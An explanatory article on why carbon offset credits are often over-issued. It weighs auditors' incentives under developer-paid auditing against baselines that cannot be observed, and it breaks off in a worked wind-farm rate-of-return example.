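# Auditor incentives and unverifiable baselines as explanations of carbon offset failure

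## What does a carbon offset auditor check?

A carbon credit is a certificate stating that a project has avoided or removed one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, meaning a tonne of carbon dioxide or the amount of another greenhouse gas that warms the climate as much. A credit is called an offset when a buyer uses it to compensate for a tonne emitted elsewhere. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, allowed richer countries to use credits to meet part of their targets. Companies also buy them voluntarily, often to sell flights or coffee as carbon neutral. *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?* (Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi, 2025) puts the total issued by the main programmes at about 5.2 billion tonnes.

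Carbon offset programmes require an outside auditor to approve a project before its credits are sold. But researchers who re-examined audited projects have mostly found that they cut emissions by less than their credits represented, and sometimes not at all. Some critics blame the auditor's financial incentives, because the developer (the firm or body that runs the project and sells its credits) chooses and pays the auditor. Others think the auditor's independence matters much less, because a credit depends on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe. Much of the dispute depends on what an auditor can check.

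### From rulebook to credit

Voluntary programmes took much of their procedure from the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the UN offset programme that the Kyoto Protocol created. Verra, a US non-profit, runs the largest voluntary programme. It is a registry in the broad sense, meaning that it approves the rules, reviews the audits and issues the credits.

A project developer first chooses a registry and a methodology, which is the rulebook for calculating credits from one type of project, such as cookstoves or threatened forest. Hundreds of methodologies are in use. The developer then writes a project design document that describes the activity and forecasts the emissions it will save. Next, the developer hires an auditor from the registry's approved list, according to *The Voluntary Carbon Market* (Battocletti, Enriques and Romano, 2024). The process takes between eighteen months and six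 years from first assessment to first credit.

The auditor has two jobs, validation and verification. In validation, according to Verra's *Validation and Verification*, the auditor determines whether the project meets the programme's rules, and the developer can then apply to register it. The developer runs the project, measures the results and writes a monitoring report. In verification, the auditor confirms that the reported results happened and that the developer calculated them as the rules require. The developer pays for both. Under the CDM, different firms do the two jobs, while Verra lets a project go through both at once.

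The file then goes to the registry. Under Verra's *VCS Program Guide* (2025), Verra checks that the documents are complete and may also review them for accuracy. These reviews are meant to establish that the auditor assessed the project properly and explained how. They "do not replace validation or verification," according to the guide. Verra's staff sometimes watch audits in progress or visit an auditor's offices, but the registry relies on the auditor's report for most of what happened on the ground.

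The developer also pays the registry. Under its July 2026 fee schedule, Verra (2026) charges 3,750 dollars to review a registration, 5,000 dollars to review a verification (half of it an advance on later fees) and a levy of 23 cents for each tonne the developer claims. The levy on a claim of 240,000 tonnes is 55,200 dollars. Battocletti and colleagues objected to an earlier schedule because a registry paid per credit earns more by certifying more. The current schedule partly meets this objection, since the developer owes the same levy even if Verra's reviewers halve the claim, but a registry still earns more if it attracts bigger claims.

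Auditors also pay registries, though the sums are small. An auditor needs accreditation from a recognised body and Verra's approval, and must pay an annual fee that starts at 5,000 dollars. Verra can warn or suspend an auditor whose work falls short. So although the developer decides whether to hire the auditor again, a firm that passed every project would run some risk of losing its licence from the registry. The size of that risk is hard to judge. Battocletti and colleagues report that the main registries complain of a shortage of auditors, which makes it harder for them to be selective.

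Project developers usually select and pay their own auditors, an arrangement called client-paid auditing. A few registries do it differently. Under ERS's *Validation and Verification Procedure*, the registry's secretariat appoints the auditor, who reports to both the secretariat and the developer.

### The arithmetic of one forest

Methodologies differ in their details but share one formula:

credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage

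Project emissions are what the site emitted while the project was running. Leakage is emissions that the project shifted elsewhere, as when loggers who are shut out of one forest cut down another. The baseline is the developer's estimate of the counterfactual, which is what the emissions would actually have been without the project.

Additionality is closely tied to the baseline. A project is additional if it would not have gone ahead without income from credits. Suppose a developer claims credits for a wind farm it would have built anyway. The wind farm then belongs in the baseline, the subtraction gives zero, and every credit is unearned. Battocletti and colleagues divide additionality into regulatory and financial parts. An auditor can settle the regulatory part by reading the law, since a project the law already requires is not additional. For the financial part, someone has to establish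 what the developer would have done with less money.

A hypothetical forest covers 100,000 hectares and holds 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare. For the baseline, the developer assumes that 1% of the forest would disappear each year without the project, which is 1,000 hectares, or 300,000 tonnes. With the project running, satellite images show a loss of 0.2%, which is 200 hectares, or 60,000 tonnes. If there is no leakage, the registry issues 240,000 credits for the year, one for each tonne of the difference.

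Suppose, though, that without the project the forest would have lost only 0.4%. The true baseline would then be 120,000 tonnes of emissions, and the project would have saved 60,000. The other 180,000 credits, three out of every four, would represent no emission cuts. Issuing more credits than the emission cuts a project caused is called over-crediting.

Auditors can check most of the inputs. They can compare the area with maps and land titles, test the carbon stock by measuring trees in sample plots, and check the observed loss against satellite images. Errors still get through. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 12 forest projects whose developers put the carbon per hectare 23–30% above values in the scientific literature. If the forest in the example really held 240 tonnes per hectare,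 the developer's figure would be 25% too high, and the same calculation with the correct figure would yield 192,000 credits, 48,000 fewer. A careful auditor could find this error by measuring the trees.

An auditor cannot verify the 1%, the share of the forest that the developer predicts would be lost in a year without the project. Developers of such projects have typically derived this figure from past deforestation in a reference area that they select under the methodology's criteria. An auditor can confirm that the area meets the criteria and that the developer's calculations are correct, but neither check shows how much of the project's forest would otherwise have been lost, because the project went ahead. Nothing an auditor could see on a site visit would show that the true figure was 0.4% rather than 1%.

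Auditors can check only some leakage. Satellite images show clearing just outside the project boundary, but if a project reduces the timber supply and raises the price, the extra felling may happen in another country. Romm and colleagues cite a study of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru in which 29 claimed no leakage and 28 deducted a median of 6% for it. Published estimates of leakage through the timber market are typically above 70%.

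### How large the over-crediting is

Probst and colleagues made the broadest measurement, pooling 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The project types covered had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits issued. They estimate that 160 million of these, or about one in six, represented real emission reductions. The share was 68% for the destruction of HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant manufacture, 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves. For wind power in China and improved forest management in the United States, the underlying studies found no statistically significant reduction, and Probst and colleagues count these as zero. The invented forest project, where a quarter of the credits represented real reductions, would be about average for avoided deforestation.

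Romm and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and concluded that the most widely used programmes often overstate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more. This confirmation is less independent than it looks, because the review takes its largest number from the same synthesis.

All these figures depend on a researcher's substitute for the developer's baseline. The forest studies compare project land with similar land outside any project. One cookstove trial in India randomly assigned stoves among 187 households and compared fuel use. For chemical plants, researchers looked at how much waste gas a plant produced when it could not earn credits for destroying it. These comparisons are much better than a reference area picked by the seller, but researchers are still estimating a counterfactual, especially in the forest studies, where their estimates do not agree closely. Two teams assessed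 the same 26 forest projects. One found that 10.5% of the credits were real and the other found 18.5%, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated (0.4). Across their full samples, which only partly overlapped, the estimates were 8% and 42%.

The synthesis's estimates changed with its methods. An earlier version, *Systematic review of the actual emissions reductions of carbon offset projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2023), put the real share of credits at 12% and extended that figure to the whole voluntary market in four sectors. The final version raised the cookstove figure from 0.4% to 11% and limited its total to the kinds of project that the studies cover. Those kinds are not a random sample of the market, and researchers may well have first studied the ones they distrusted. However, the total also leaves out forests that later burn and tonnes that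 two parties both count, so Probst and colleagues regard 812 million as a lower bound. Readers can have little confidence in the exact percentage for any single project but a good deal in the overall finding of over-crediting, since even the highest forest estimate, 42%, leaves more than half the credits unearned.

### Who or what is to blame

A gap of this size is compatible with either explanation, so each needs stating at full strength.

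One explanation of offset failure is that auditors have an incentive to be lenient. A project document involves many judgement calls, including which reference area to use, which years to average and how much leakage to deduct. An auditor who resists the developer's choices risks losing the next contract, while one who accepts them rarely faces consequences. Buyers don't punish lenient auditors, because they look at the registry's name rather than the auditor's, and many prefer cheap credits to sound ones. Romm and colleagues argue that because the auditor's client is the developer and not the purchaser, its main incentive is to deliver results that please the developer. On this explanation, over-crediting can occur without anyone lying, as long as auditors keep deciding doubtful cases in the developer's favour, and it should shrink once someone else hires the auditor.

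According to the rival account, over-crediting would occur even if the auditor were perfectly honest and had perfect instruments. The developer knows whether the project would have gone ahead without credits, and the auditor does not. Developers whose projects were going ahead regardless have the most to gain from applying, because joining costs them little beyond the paperwork, a problem economists call adverse selection. Romm and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Chinese manufacturers in the CDM which concluded that adverse selection can arise even when technical monitoring is essentially perfect. The argument depends on selection. If baselines were merely uncertain, some would be too low and the errors might roughly cancel, but developers decide both which projects to submit and which baselines to propose. If this account is right, changing who pays the auditor would leave most of the over-crediting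 in place.

The rules themselves may also permit too many credits, a third explanation that the debate over auditor incentives and unverifiable baselines tends to crowd out. California's forest programme often sets the baseline at the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. One of the studies that Probst and colleagues pooled examined 90 projects under these rules and found that the enrolled land had been harvested less than average for decades before joining. Its owners could therefore earn credits for carbon above the baseline without changing how they managed the land. An honest auditor who measured every tree would still have had to approve these claims, because they complied with the rules. The harvest history was available, however, and a stricter rule could have used it.

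Cookstove projects support the same conclusion. Most of the methodologies let developers estimate how often households use a new stove from occasional surveys, and people tend to give the answer they think the developer wants. Only one of the methodologies reviewed requires a meter on the stove or its fuel. Stove use can be measured, so the problem cannot be an unobservable counterfactual. Nor is an auditor being lenient by accepting a survey that the methodology allows. The registry chooses the rule, and it competes with other registries for developers' business.

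The causes can also make each other worse. A loose methodology lets a developer propose a wider range of baselines, and an auditor paid by the developer has little reason to argue for the low end of that range.

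## Does being paid by the developer make auditors lenient?

Developers need a new verification for each batch of credits, so an auditor who argues for the low end of a developer's range could lose years of fees. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* is an interview with two critics of client-paid auditing: Cynthia Giles, who ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency under President Obama, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Giles says auditors compete for this repeat business. The pressure to be lenient also grows with the share of credits that are unearned. If that share is 80%, as some research suggests, an accurate auditor would have to refuse most of the credits its clients request, and Giles doubts that any auditing firm could survive doing so.

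The shortage of auditors weakens this argument somewhat. The *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026) from the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets a quality threshold for credits, found that 14 crediting programmes had approved about 80 auditors between them. Only 11 had approval from five or more programmes. It also reports that ten firms did about 99% of recent verifications under the CDM. A busy auditor with few competitors has less to fear from losing a client, and a developer who drops a strict auditor may wait a long time for another. Still, ten firms can compete hard for the largest developers.

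When a company's auditor is lenient, investors and lenders who relied on the accounts usually lose money, and they sue. One American jury held the auditors of the computer firm Miniscribe liable to investors for 200 million dollars. No one in a carbon credit sale has the same reason to challenge a lenient auditor. A company that wants to offset 10,000 tonnes of emissions on paper can use unearned credits as well as real ones, and the unearned ones are often cheaper. Registries also have little reason to object, because their fees rise with developers' claims. *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a paper for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., found that fees on issued credits made up nearly 80% of Verra's revenue in 2023, about 23 million dollars.

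The voluntary carbon market shrank from about $2 billion in 2021 to about $500 million in 2024 as doubts about credits spread. Buyers responded to scandal by leaving the whole market, which gave individual auditors little reason to become stricter. A lenient auditor keeps its whole fee but bears only a small part of the damage to everyone's reputation.

Lund (2010) made this argument about the CDM in *Dysfunctional Delegation*, before the recent scandals. He used delegation theory, which deals with what happens when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own. The principal was the CDM's Executive Board, the UN body in charge of the mechanism. It accredited private auditors to supervise projects on the ground but let developers select and pay them. Lund pointed out that sellers and buyers of credits have an interest only in the right to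 count emission cuts, not in the cuts themselves, so the mechanism depended on the auditors. But the auditors had an economic reason to let projects through, because leniency earned them a good name among clients.

Lund proposed that the board select and pay the auditors, and that it replace the rules for determining additionality to make decisions less arbitrary. Under the old rules, even an auditor the board had hired would have had to decide whether a developer would have built the project anyway. Lund evidently didn't expect a change in who paid the auditors to make those decisions sound.

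### Bias without dishonesty

Auditors can be lenient without being corrupt. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) argued that most audit failures come from self-serving bias, the largely unconscious tendency to read ambiguous evidence in one's own or one's client's favour. On their account, the bias affects how auditors weigh the evidence. Auditors seldom reach an honest conclusion and then misreport it, so appealing to their integrity does little good.

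A series of experiments used a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Researchers assigned participants to the plaintiff or the defendant and gave everyone the same documents. Participants predicted what an impartial judge had awarded, then tried to negotiate a settlement in pairs. They had nothing to gain by misstating their predictions, since the other side would never see them and the judge had already ruled. Plaintiffs still predicted substantially higher awards than defendants did. Paying participants for accuracy made no measurable difference, and neither did having them write an essay arguing the other side's case. When the researchers explained the bias, participants expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. The gap shrank considerably when participants learned their role only after reading the documents, but carbon auditors always know who their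 client is before they start reading.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor, a gap that would appear by chance about four times in a hundred. The auditors also gave their own figures for the disputed items. Those working for the company gave figures more favourable to it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

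The groups differed by eight percentage points even though the only difference in their treatment was what they read about a fictional client, and the participants had reason to be careful. They had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. A real client whom the auditor has known for years would probably have a stronger effect.

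In a second experiment, the same researchers tested whether money causes the bias. They put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

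Some advisers received a flat fee, some were paid more when their client's result was better, and some were paid through whatever further business the client chose to give them. The type of pay did not significantly affect their private estimates. With only 56 advisers across six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. But Moore and colleagues found a clear bias even among advisers on a flat fee, who gained nothing from it, and concluded that answering to a client matters more than the money. If that is right, a registry that paid auditors itself but let developers keep choosing and briefing them might remove the financial threat and leave much of the bias.

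Bias can also build up over time. Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, argued that lapses begin with small decisions where the professional principle is unclear, and that people then continue because stopping would mean admitting an earlier mistake. A carbon auditor who approves a generous baseline at validation and returns to verify the results is in that position. Extra scrutiny may not remove this bias. Giles described an experiment in which financial auditors who had to explain their reasoning to a panel became more biased towards the client's view.

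All this research is on accountants and laboratory volunteers, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size in carbon markets. Small concessions can still add up. Giles told the environmental news site Mongabay about counting more than 100 judgements in a single audit. In the hypothetical forest, the true loss rate of 0.4% a year justified 60,000 credits. An auditor who accepted a loss rate of 0.5% and a carbon stock 10% too high would approve 99,000 credits, 65% too many, though neither concession looks outrageous alone. But the developer claimed 240,000, which required a loss rate two and a half times the true one. An eight-point shift in approval rates is weak evidence that leniency explains an error that large, unless carbon audits leave much more room for interpretation than company accounts do.

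Being paid by the developer probably does make auditors lenient. Bazerman and colleagues listed flexible standards as one thing that worsens the bias, because an auditor can easily justify the convenient reading. They also pointed out that auditors know the people a bad report would hurt, while the victims of a lenient one are anonymous and suffer later. The contrast is even sharper for carbon, because nobody can identify the victims of an extra tonne of carbon dioxide even afterwards. According to a summary by Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that stricter accounting standards were unlikely to help, because even a little ambiguity is enough to bias judgements. If so, the better rules that Lund hopes will repair the offset system would also have a limited effect.

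Hackenbrack and Nelson (1996) tested how auditors apply a vague standard by asking them to decide whether a client could "reasonably estimate" an amount. The researchers varied whether the standard allowed the more flattering accounting method when the answer was yes or when it was no. They also varied how much risk the client posed to the auditor. At moderate risk, the auditors allowed the flattering method, and at high risk they required the cautious one. In both cases they interpreted "reasonably estimate" to support their choice.

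The high-risk result is evidence against the claim by Bazerman and colleagues that threats of later punishment have little effect, because auditors became cautious when they had enough to lose. Carbon auditors seldom have that much to lose from approving too many credits. According to ICVCM, programmes are uneven in how far they hold auditors accountable for errors that lead to excess credits, and this weakens the incentive to be diligent.

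### The 95 projects

There is less direct evidence about carbon auditors. The most discussed is *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (Giles and Coglianese, 2025), an editorial published in *Science* in July 2025 and backed by a longer report. Giles and Coglianese examined the audits of 95 forest, rice and cookstove projects on Verra's registry that Verra or peer-reviewed research later found to have substantially overclaimed credits. The projects had been through 305 audits, and 21 of the 33 auditors that had Verra's approval at the end of 2024 had carried out at least one of them. Giles and Coglianese concluded that critics should focus more on the structure of the system than on individual firms.

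The count rules out the possibility that two or three rogue firms approved everything, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of client payment. Every project was in the sample because it had failed, so the sample can't show how often audits fail. It also has no comparison group, such as similar projects whose auditors a registry had appointed, or sound projects that the same firms had audited. Almost any widespread cause would produce a high count. If 95 developers had each picked one of 33 equally busy auditors at random, about 31 of the auditors would have appeared at least once. Real auditors are not equally busy, which lowers the expected number, but the arithmetic is the same whether they were biased, honest but unable to check the baseline, or correctly applying a bad rule.

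One case in the editorial does point to leniency. An auditor agreed that a forest project deserved a fire-risk rating of zero, despite having seen unattended fires throughout the site. The difficulty of observing a counterfactual doesn't explain this rating, because the fires were visible. But a single case can't show how common such conduct is, and Giles and Coglianese rely mostly on research from other fields to argue that being paid by the developer causes leniency. That research includes a field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

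Five days after the editorial, Verra replied that the 95 projects were under 4% of the 2,485 it had registered, and that Giles and Coglianese had picked them knowing that the projects overstated their credits. This is a fair objection to treating the sample as a failure rate. But the 4% isn't a failure rate either, because it doesn't show how many of the other projects would survive the same scrutiny.

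Verra's other, more damaging statistical point is that, by its initial review, only four auditors were responsible for most of the faulty validations among the 95 projects. This is compatible with Giles and Coglianese's count of 21, which included every kind of audit. Auditors approve the baseline at validation, and a firm that later verified a year's results may have had no reason to re-examine it. So the auditors who passed the disputed baselines may be a much smaller group than the 21. But a few large firms do much of the work in this market. Verra didn't compare the four firms' share of faulty validations with their share of all validations, so it's unclear whether they were unusually lenient or simply did more validations.

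Verra also argued that the projects had failed for different reasons. It blamed the cookstove cases on alleged fraud by a developer and the forest cases on outdated methodologies that it had since replaced, and said it had suspended four auditors over the rice cases. It added that the sources Giles and Coglianese cited did not identify auditors' performance as an issue. That last claim is hard to sustain, because in the same reply Verra quotes a passage citing reviews that found little evidence of "greater due diligence by auditors" after earlier forest rules became tighter. Ostfeld also quotes researchers who examined four of Verra's forest methodologies and attributed the worst over-crediting more to poor implementation by developers and poor verification by auditors than to the written requirements.

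Verra defended the arrangement by saying that the party seeking certification usually pays for it, in finance and food safety as well as in carbon. It said that developers and auditors have to negotiate the price of each audit because projects differ so much, and that independence depends on safeguards such as accreditation and review by Verra's staff. *Caveat emptor*, a post on REDD-Monitor, a blog critical of offsetting, reproduces Coglianese and Giles's reply. They said that a conflict of interest doesn't disappear just because other industries share it, and that Verra had not disputed its existence. They also argued that Verra's own fees leave it badly placed to make auditors tougher.

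The auditors' trade body, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies (IAVVB), published a rebuttal around the start of August 2025, accusing Giles and Coglianese of "misrepresentation through selective sampling" and of misunderstanding what auditors do. Giles and Coglianese replied that they had never presented the 95 projects as typical, and had chosen known failures to see whether a few auditors or many had approved them. They also noted that the IAVVB had acknowledged "subjective bias" in auditors' work and said the practical obstacles to reform were unresolved.

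Their account of the sample is accurate, but another part of their reply to Verra weakens their case more than they seem to notice. They wrote that why the projects were over-credited "isn't the point," since crime, mistakes and unwarranted assumptions can all play a role. The point, they said, is that many auditors signed off. This is a good answer to anyone who tells buyers to trust a credit because an auditor approved it, but it doesn't help show that being paid by developers caused the auditors' failures. An auditor with no financial tie to the developer might also have signed off if the developer falsified its data skilfully or the methodology allowed an inflated baseline.

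### Guarantee or conformity check

Part of the disagreement is over what an audit is meant to establish. Verra has claimed that auditors ensure a project's climate impacts are real, and other promoters of the market have described audits as independent confirmation that a project achieves the cuts it claims. But when Verra answered its critics, it said the auditor's job was to decide whether a project had credibly followed rules that the auditor does not make. The IAVVB took the same position and said that the programme operator is responsible for issuing credits. Coglianese and Giles replied that buyers might be disheartened to learn this.

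The narrower description is closer to the formal position. ICVCM says auditors' responsibilities are mainly limited to checking conformity with specified criteria, and acknowledges that some people take an audit as a judgement of a credit's overall quality. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist and lawyer, told the news outlet Drilled that nobody asks the auditor for an independent view of whether the developer's claims make sense. When the methodology is weak, Cullenward said, verification is "effectively window dressing" however well the auditor does the job. Practice is less settled, because Verra has recently criticised auditors for missing problems that lay outside the methodology's requirements, according to Giles.

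If auditors only check whether projects follow the rules, a credit can be unearned even though no auditor has failed. That answers much of the criticism of auditors, but it shifts the blame to the registries that write or approve the rules, and it leaves buyers without the assurance that promoters have offered them. In its proposals for penalties, the ICVCM working group similarly wanted programmes to hold auditors responsible for errors caused by their own poor work, but not for those caused by a methodology's limitations.

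A conformity check also leaves room for bias. Coglianese pointed out that many of the criteria are qualitative, such as whether an assumption is appropriate or a source reliable. Verra instructs developers to be conservative where they are uncertain, and an auditor has to decide whether a choice was conservative enough. Giles and Coglianese report that approved projects ignored such instructions and chose methods that produced more credits. So an auditor whose job is only to apply the rules can still apply them in the client's favour.

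Giles and Coglianese also accept the main premise of the rival explanation. Coglianese told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that the system requires assurance about "a counterfactual world that can't be observed," and Giles said that nobody can take a sample to check whether a credit is real. Giles said most projects went wrong in their assumptions about this counterfactual, because developers routinely chose the ones that yielded the most credits. They argue that auditors' bias can influence their judgments because there is no observable answer. But the lack of an observable answer would also hamper an unbiased auditor. Giles said that auditors are not the only problem and will not be the only solution. Benedict Probst, who led the synthesis of 2,346 projects, told Mongabay that fixing the audits would often still leave flawed methodologies.

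## In what sense can a baseline not be verified?

Critics and defenders of auditors accept that nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. They disagree about how much follows from this, partly because "unverifiable" can mean four different things. The first is that nobody can observe this counterfactual. The second is that researchers can estimate it, but only with a wide margin of error. The third is that the developer knows things an outsider can't confirm, such as its true costs and intentions. The fourth, and most radical, is that there is no fact about what would have happened.

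The differences matter for the dispute about auditors because a tougher auditor with access to the developer's files could uncover some hidden costs, but no auditor could verify a baseline if there is no fact about what would have happened without the project.

### One outcome seen, one missing

Statisticians express the claim that nobody sees the counterfactual with two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what a site emits in a given year with the project, and Y(0) is what the same site would emit in the same year without it. Leaving leakage aside, the number of credits the project has earned is its effect:

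effect = Y(0) − Y(1)

Once the project goes ahead, an auditor can measure Y(1) but not Y(0), because Y(0) never happens. In the hypothetical forest, Y(1) was 60,000 tonnes and the true Y(0) was 120,000, though the developer claimed it was 300,000.

Lang (2012), in *Counterfactuals and REDD*, quotes the writer Dan Welch's description of offsets as an imaginary commodity, made by "deducting what you hope happens from what you guess would have happened." The phrase "what you hope happens" is unfair to a project that already has measured results.

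In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) used the term "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that nobody can observe the same unit's outcomes both with and without a treatment. The problem also arises outside carbon markets. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend that year on the old one, yet schools can still compare teaching programmes. So the missing outcome cannot by itself explain why carbon credits have failed so often.

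Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things would have stayed as they were. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a light come on is sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, but they would not be sure if the light had been flickering on and off all evening. The assumption is reasonable for some offset projects. A landfill that has released methane for years, with no law against it and no profit in capturing the gas, would almost certainly have continued to release it. The assumption is less safe for a forest close to expanding farmland, because conditions there are already changing.

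The other way is to use averages. Suppose a government picks 100 of 200 forests by lottery and protects them. Over the next year, the protected forests emit an average of 60,000 tonnes each and the others emit 120,000. Because a lottery chose the groups, the protected forests would have emitted roughly the same average as the others without protection, so protection prevented about 60,000 tonnes of emissions per forest. The average of Y(0) − Y(1) equals the average of Y(0) minus the average of Y(1), and researchers can measure those two averages on different forests.

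These figures are not enough to work out what any single forest saved. The averages would be the same if every protected forest saved 60,000 tonnes, or if half saved 120,000 and the rest saved nothing. A buyer with an equal share in all 100 forests could be fairly confident of the total, but registries issue credits project by project, and a buyer of one forest's credits could not be confident of what that forest saved.

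Carbon markets also don't assign forests to projects by lottery. If developers mostly enrol forests that nobody was about to clear, the forests left outside will have a higher Y(0), the deforestation expected without a project, than those inside. Researchers then have to find comparison land that faced similar pressures, and they can't fully test whether the pressures were similar.

### How wide the error is

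Rana, Fleischman and Sharma think the assumptions behind such comparisons often fail in forests. REDD-Monitor's *New research shows that social-ecological complexity creates “high levels of uncertainty”* summarises their study of a forest protection project in Jari Pará, Brazil, and a tree-planting project in India. Causal estimates normally assume that treating one plot doesn't affect another, and that no unmeasured factor influences both where a project operates and how the forest fares. These assumptions are hard to defend where roads, cattle and farms all affect one another. In Jari Pará, the project appeared to reduce forest loss in places with many farms and increase it in places with few. The researchers found wide uncertainty in both cases and concluded that attributing a change to one carbon-funded project is probably impossible.

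Two projects are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, and the finding about farms is itself an estimate of the project's effect. Wide error is also a serious obstacle to certifying an exact number of tonnes, but a much smaller one to catching gross over-crediting. Suppose researchers could only place the hypothetical forest's Y(0) between 80,000 and 160,000 tonnes. They couldn't tell whether the forest had earned 20,000 credits or 100,000, but they could reject the developer's claim to 240,000.

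### Whether there is a fact to find

Larry Lohmann, a writer and activist with the advocacy group The Corner House, rejects the idea of a true baseline. In *The Problem is not ‘Bad Baselines’ but the Concept of Counterfactual Baselines* (2016), he argued that no criterion can separate additional projects from non-additional ones, and that it is therefore nonsense to condemn a project as non-additional.

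Lohmann was responding to a discussion of a study by Seyller and colleagues of two REDD+ projects, in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Madagascar. REDD+ programmes pay for reducing deforestation and forest degradation. Seyller and colleagues concluded that the projects' baselines amounted to "untestable guesses", and Chris Lang, who runs REDD-Monitor, called such baselines fraudulent. In a post on REDD-Monitor, Lohmann replied that this charge shields offsetting itself from blame, because calling one baseline fraudulent or inflated implies that an honest one was available and that reform could supply it. He complained that Seyller and colleagues admitted that uncertainty about the right baseline could not be eliminated, yet still wrote as if someone might one day set it correctly.

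Lohmann's argument is a good warning against assuming that every bad baseline has a correct replacement. But Lohmann moves from the claim that nobody can verify a baseline to the claim that there is no fact to verify, and the second doesn't follow from the first. Nobody can now count the trees that stood on a particular hectare in 1700, but there was some number of them. Lohmann could answer that those trees existed, whereas the world without the project never did. That is a real difference, and some questions about what would have happened may have no definite answer because the outcome depended on chance. For example, whether a logging company would have bought a forest might have depended on a meeting that never took place. Even then, some baselines are better than others. If the forest had a one in ten chance of being cleared, a baseline that assumed it was certain to be cleared was wrong.

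Some projects are also plainly non-additional. *How additional is the CDM?*, a 2016 assessment of the UN mechanism's rules, discusses developers who applied for credits after starting their projects. They were supposed to show that they had considered the CDM when they decided to invest, but an earlier study found that only 36% of those seeking retroactive credits had supplied the evidence. A company that had never heard of carbon credits when it built a dam can't have built it for the credits, so there is at least one usable criterion. It settles only easy cases, because a company that would have built the dam anyway can still mention credits in its board minutes.

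Lohmann's last step contradicts the rest of the argument. Lohmann starts from the premise that nobody can verify whether any single project helps or harms the climate, then concludes that offsets as a whole must be making climate change worse. They would do so only if buyers emitted extra tonnes that the projects failed to save. The conclusion is therefore a claim about average additionality, which Lohmann has just said is meaningless.

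A more modest version of the thesis is harder to dismiss, because "without the project" can describe several scenarios. Suppose every new wind farm in a country earns credits. If one developer withdrew, a rival might build on the same site, and emissions would hardly change. If the whole credit programme disappeared, perhaps half the wind farms would never be built. The baseline depends on which scenario is chosen for comparison. A methodology can specify one, but an auditor can't discover the right choice by investigation.

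The answer can also change over time. *How additional is the CDM?* gives the example of an urban railway. For some years it may be reasonable to assume that passengers would otherwise have driven, but streets have limited capacity, and the city might eventually have had to solve its transport problem anyway.

Other specialists treat the counterfactual as uncertain but open to evidence. In *Expert Report*, Broekhoff (2022), who has helped to design offset programmes, assessed the Dutch airline KLM's claims about offsetting flights. The report defines a credit's quality as the level of confidence that using it lowers emissions. Confidence can be higher for some projects than others, and Broekhoff gives the example of destroying methane where no law or profit motive encourages it. Lohmann's thesis doesn't allow for this difference. Yet Broekhoff concluded that credits can't reliably cancel fossil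 emissions tonne for tonne, partly because additionality always involves some subjectivity and error.

The UN's newest rules also treat additionality as a matter of degree. UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, whose current version took effect in May 2026, governs the Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism. It allows some types of project to qualify by passing a performance threshold, as long as a project that passes is at least 90% likely to be additional. The rule therefore allows some unearned credits, and how many depends on the mix of projects that apply.

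### Replacing intentions with tests

Auditors are better placed to reduce hidden information than the other three problems. Offset programmes try not to rely on a developer's word about its intentions, so they test the project's finances, the obstacles it faces and what similar firms do, all of which leave more evidence. The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) sets out the standard procedure.

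The developer lists the realistic alternatives, including the same project without credits, and drops any that break laws people generally obey. It must then show that the project would be financially unattractive without credits (investment analysis) or that some obstacle would prevent it (barrier analysis). It must also show that similar projects are not already widespread, or explain why this one is different (common practice analysis). A project that is the first of its kind in the area can skip all these steps. The auditor must assess the reliability of all the data, assumptions and justifications.

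More than three-quarters of CDM projects used investment analysis. The analysis is simplest when a project has no income except credits, since the developer only has to show that a cheaper alternative exists. But most projects sell electricity or something else. Their developers usually compare the expected return with a benchmark, which is meant to be the lowest return that would attract an investor. If the return without credits is below the benchmark, the test treats the project as one that would not have gone ahead without them.

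### A wind farm near the hurdle

Suppose a wind farm costs 100 to build and earns 13.5 a year for 20 years. Its internal rate of return is the interest rate r at which those earnings are worth exactly the initial outlay:

100 = 13.5/(1 + r) + 13.5/(1 + r)² + … + 13.5/(1 + r)²⁰

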